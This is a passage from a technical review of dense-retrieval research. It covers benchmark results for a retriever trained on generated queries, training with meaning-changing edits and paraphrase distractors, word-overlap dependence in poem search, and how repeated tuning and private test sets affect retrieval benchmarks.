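At test time, the retriever also receives an instruction for each task, such as one to find snippets "by the same author across different topics". The table below gives nDCG@10, computed with the extended labels where they exist. For three tasks, Qwen3.6 27B also reranked the top 100 results.

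| Task | Best earlier single search | GPT-5.2 search agent | OBLIQ-IR alone | OBLIQ-IR, reranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter-Conflict | 0.132 | 0.215 | 0.159 | 0.212 |
| Math Meta-Program | 0.147 | 0.207 | 0.178 | 0.215 |
| Writing-Style | 0.164 | 0.061 | 0.211 | Not used |
| Congress Hearings | 0.083 | 0.183 | 0.187 | 0.281 |
| WildChat Errors | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.025 | Not reported |

OBLIQ-IR beat every earlier single search on the four tasks its training covered. Its Twitter score may be too low, because OBLIQ-IR came out after the pooling. With the original labels, the reranked system scored 0.177 and the agent scored 0.141.

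Word matching is also unlikely to explain the Congress result. On average, the training queries for that task shared 36% of their content words with the source passage, compared with 10% for the official queries. The retriever did well on queries with much less overlap than those it had trained on.

OBLIQ-IR scored about a quarter as high as Gemini-Embedding-2 on WildChat, the closest thing to a test on an unfamiliar task. The developers report that every mix of training data they tried lowered the WildChat score. WildChat has only 40 queries, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but nothing suggests that training on four kinds of hidden attribute helped with a fifth.

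The developers acknowledge that they knew the benchmark when they chose the prompts, and they make no claim about unseen tasks. They say the right test would be to leave out one task at a time during training, but they did not run it. They also didn't test ordinary search or compare their prompts with a general request for hard queries. Their tables leave out the NV-Embed model they started from, so it isn't clear how much of each score came from the new training.

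It is reasonable for an operator with a fixed collection to train a retriever on the documents it will search. *CustomIR* (Paull, 2025) proposes this, using generated queries to adapt a retriever to a known corpus. The adapted retriever's score on that corpus is poor evidence of how well it would perform on any other.

### A gain on one task and a loss on another

For Writing-Style, the developers added 5,000 training pairs chosen by a separate authorship model, which had been trained on Reddit posts to place texts by the same author close together. This model linked each snippet in the benchmark's corpus to its three nearest neighbours, and the retriever trained on a sample of those links. Among the links that could be checked against the benchmark's labels, 45.2% joined texts by the same author, compared with 1.8% of random pairs.

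These pairs raised the Writing-Style score from 0.096 to 0.211. The authorship model scored 0.206 when used directly as a retriever, so most of the ability seems to come from that model. Knowledge of style carried over from Reddit posts to longer prose.

Adding more of these pairs helped Writing-Style but damaged the results on Congress:

| Authorship pairs in training | Writing-Style | Congress Hearings |
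|---|---|---|
| None | 0.096 | 0.196 |
| 5,000 | 0.211 | 0.187 |
| 31,167, added to the other writing data | 0.331 | 0.091 |
| 31,167, replacing the other writing data | 0.374 | 0.055 |

Someone who looked only at Writing-Style would choose the last version, which is the worst of the four on Congress.

### Training on edits that change the meaning

A natural remedy for a retriever that misses a "not" is to train it on sentences that differ by a "not". Ralev, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization*, tested what this does to ordinary search. They trained one copy of each of four dense retrievers on 100,000 examples from Natural Questions. A second copy trained on a mixture in which 19% of the examples contained a small edit that changed the meaning. The edits added or removed a negation, swapped words or roles, or reversed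 a spatial relation. These are the average nDCG@10 scores on NanoBEIR:

| Model | Natural Questions only | With edited sentences | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM-L6 | 0.439 | 0.401 | −8.7% |
| MiniLM-L12 | 0.467 | 0.424 | −9.2% |
| GTE-Small | 0.481 | 0.442 | −8.1% |
| GTE-ModernBERT-base | 0.543 | 0.324 | −40.3% |

The 40% drop comes from the only medium-sized model in the study, so it doesn't establish that larger models lose more. The benefit was also incomplete. Sentences edited with a negation or a spatial change moved further from the originals, but sentences with swapped words were still not clearly separated from them.

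Ralev and colleagues explain the loss by the limits of a single vector. They draw on a proof that if the vector of a phrase must stay close to the vectors of its parts, it ends up close to their scaled sum:

$$e(x_1x_2)\approx\frac{e(x_1)+e(x_2)}{\lVert e(x_1)+e(x_2)\rVert}$$

A sum doesn't depend on order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would get nearly the same vector. Training the model to separate them competes with training it to keep texts on the same topic together.

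The training examples suggest a simpler explanation for at least part of the drop in NanoBEIR scores. Each edited example used an identical copy of the sentence as the correct match and the edited version as the wrong one. A model can learn from this that any change in wording makes a text less relevant, but a paraphrase test requires it to match texts that are worded differently. If the scores still fell when a paraphrase was used as the correct match, the explanation based on single vectors would be much stronger. Training also took only about four minutes per model, and a longer run or a smaller share of edited examples might reduce the drop.

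Developers can instead leave small differences to a second stage that compares the words of the query with those of each candidate. One common method is MaxSim, the score that late-interaction models use. If the query has m tokens with vectors q_i, and the candidate's token vectors are c_j, its average form is:

$$F(q,c)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_j\cos(q_i,c_j)$$

MaxSim scores each query token only by its best match, wherever that match appears in the document. Every word of "the dog bit the man" therefore has a match in "the man bit the dog". MaxSim improved the NanoBEIR ranking but gave the edited sentences almost the same scores as identical ones. A small neural network that examined the whole grid of token similarities separated them much better. An improvement on ordinary search is therefore weak evidence that a reranker can detect a reversed meaning.

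### Training with paraphrases of the query

Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (2026), in *Your Prompt Should Do More*, found a much cheaper improvement for a different fault. Many embedding models accept an instruction with the query, such as to retrieve a passage that answers a question. The researchers checked whether the models follow it by adding a paraphrase of each question to the corpus. For "how do I fix a leaking tap", such a distractor might be "what is the way to repair a dripping tap?" It means the same as the query but doesn't answer it. (In a search for duplicate questions it would be the right result, so the instruction decides.)

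They then trained Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B on SQuAD, a set of questions and Wikipedia passages that answer them. In half of the examples, the paraphrase was one of the wrong results. In other examples, which asked for text with a similar meaning, the paraphrase was the right result. The table shows Recall@1 on test questions.

| Corpus | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.724 | 0.706 |
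| With unrelated questions added | 0.685 | 0.702 |
| With a paraphrase of each query added | 0.014 | 0.470 |

Before training, the model nearly always returned the question instead of its answer. It improved after training with paraphrases as wrong results, but not after training on the same data without them, so the paraphrases caused the gain. Average scores for each kind of task on the English version of MTEB changed little.

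The gain was mostly limited to SQuAD. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the trained model improved only slightly when the corpus contained paraphrases. Models without this extra training also resisted such distractors better on some tasks than on others. Adding paraphrases lowered multilingual-e5-large-instruct's Recall@1 from 0.994 to 0.954 on Tatoeba, a test of finding translations, and from 0.074 to 0.007 on ARC-Challenge. These are its best scores over all the instructions tried.

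The small drop in the ordinary SQuAD score, from 0.724 to 0.706, doesn't contradict the losses that Ralev and colleagues found. Myntti and colleagues kept paraphrases as correct results under a different instruction, so their training didn't penalize every rewording. The training may also have harmed ordinary retrieval slightly more than the drop shows, because practice on SQuAD questions might by itself have raised the score.

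### Do stronger models depend less on shared words?

Newer models might need no special training if general progress were already making them less dependent on word overlap. Zouak, Mani and colleagues (2026), in *What the Query Remembers*, looked for this trend by testing BM25 and nine dense retrievers on searches for classical Arabic poems. Their 244 queries for the Fann or Flop collection imitate people who half-remember a poem, and a third quote at least three consecutive words of it. Their 258 queries for the Diwan collection describe what a poem is about and rarely quote it.

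The researchers also tried indexing plain-prose explanations of the verses, written by Gemini, in place of the verses themselves. These are the shares of queries with the right poem in the top five:

| Retriever | Fann or Flop, verses | Fann or Flop, explanations | Diwan, verses | Diwan, explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.746 | 0.357 | 0.392 | 0.760 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.717 | 0.656 | 0.748 | 0.930 |

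Explanations greatly helped BM25 on Diwan but cut its score on Fann or Flop by more than half. A developer who tested them only on Diwan and then adopted them would have made searches for half-remembered lines much worse.

Zouak and colleagues measured each retriever's dependence on shared words by correlating the change in word overlap, from verses to explanations, with whether the retriever began or stopped finding each poem. On Diwan, this correlation was 0.61 for BM25 and ranged from 0.17 to 0.37 for the dense retrievers. Dense retrievers that found more poems tended to have lower correlations (rank correlation −0.73 across the nine models, p = 0.025). There was no such relationship on Fann or Flop (p > 0.5).

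The Diwan result depends heavily on Qwen3-Embedding-8B. Without it, the published figures give a correlation of about −0.62, which isn't statistically significant with eight models. Qwen3-Embedding-8B also found 75% of the poems from the verses alone, so the explanations had less room to change its results. This could lower its correlation with any predictor, and its correlation with a measure based on vector similarity was also the lowest of the nine models.

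Editing the queries gave firmer evidence. When a co-author reworded the quoted parts of 79 Fann or Flop queries while keeping their meaning, BM25's score fell from 1.000 to 0.646, and the score of Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the strongest dense retriever, fell from 0.861 to 0.671. The dense retriever depends less on quoted words than BM25 does, but it still does much worse without them. Kong and colleagues also found that larger models did not necessarily do better on SURE, which is another reason not to rely on size alone.

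### How repeated tuning spoils a public test

A developer can overfit to a public test without ever training on its questions. It is enough to try many settings, score each on the test and keep the best. Suppose m settings are equally good, with a true score of μ, and chance moves each measured score independently by a standard deviation of σ. The best measured score is then, on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best score}]=\mu+c_m\sigma$$

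For normally distributed errors, c_m is 1.87 for 20 settings and 2.51 for 100. If μ is 0.300 and σ is 0.01, the best of 20 will score about 0.319 and the best of 100 about 0.325. On fresh questions, either would fall back to about 0.300. Real settings are tested on the same questions, so their errors are correlated and the inflation is usually smaller. But the number of tries includes those of everyone who publishes on the benchmark, because teams copy each other's methods that happened to score well.

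*SmallReason-ColBERT* trained its final component 18 times with different settings and scored each version on all of BRIGHT. The scores had a standard deviation of 0.11 points, so picking the best of 18 would add about 0.2 points by chance, a small part of the model's 3.25-point gain.

Tuning each task separately can matter more. Reason-ModernColBERT, a larger competing model, has a published BRIGHT score of 22.62, obtained with a different maximum query length for each part of the benchmark. In the retest, with nearly uniform lengths, it scored 21.97. The 0.65-point drop is larger than its remaining lead over SmallReason-ColBERT. Some of the drop may reflect a real benefit of tuning, since short and long queries can need different settings, but a user with new queries would have to find those settings again.

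*OBLIQ-IR* chose the reranking method for each task on separate development queries, which avoids this problem. But it seems to have chosen the number of authorship pairs on the test queries, since its comparison of different numbers repeats the main test scores exactly. That choice could explain the lead of 0.008 over the agent on mathematics, but the jump on Writing-Style is far too large to come from it.

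Public questions can also end up in training data. Myntti and colleagues left Natural Questions and FEVER out of their experiments because the models they tested had reportedly been trained on both. Su and colleagues tested BRIGHT for leakage and found that adding its documents to the training data hardly changed the scores, but their test doesn't address repeated tuning.

### Private test sets and the cost of secrecy

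A private test set prevents developers from training on its questions or testing hundreds of settings against them. RTEB, the Retrieval Embedding Benchmark, combines public and private datasets. If a model does much better than other models on the public part but not on the private part, overfitting is one likely reason. The two parts may differ in subject or difficulty, so comparing models with each other is more useful than comparing one model's public and private scores.

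Even if the test queries are private, a team that can submit 100 versions and see each score can select one that did well by chance, so its best score will be too high. The maintainers therefore have to limit submissions or withhold exact scores. They also have to run every model themselves, which for a commercial model behind an online service means sending the private queries to the company.

More seriously, outsiders can't check a private test set. They can't measure the overlap coefficient, count unjudged documents or read the queries on which a retriever failed. Researchers discovered the very short documents in Touché 2020 and the missing labels in TREC-COVID because they could inspect both collections. In a private set, such faults could distort the ranking of retrievers for years. The maintainers can reduce the risk by publishing a random sample of queries with their labels, along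 with BM25's score and the overlap figures for the whole set. They can also release old queries after replacing them.

Keeping the questions secret also doesn't hide how the maintainers made them. *OBLIQ-IR* generated matching training data using only the benchmark's documents and a description of its query types. A private set made by a published method would reward the same kind of training, so some of its questions should come from a method that the maintainers disclose only when they retire those questions. But until then, outsiders can't know exactly what those questions measure.
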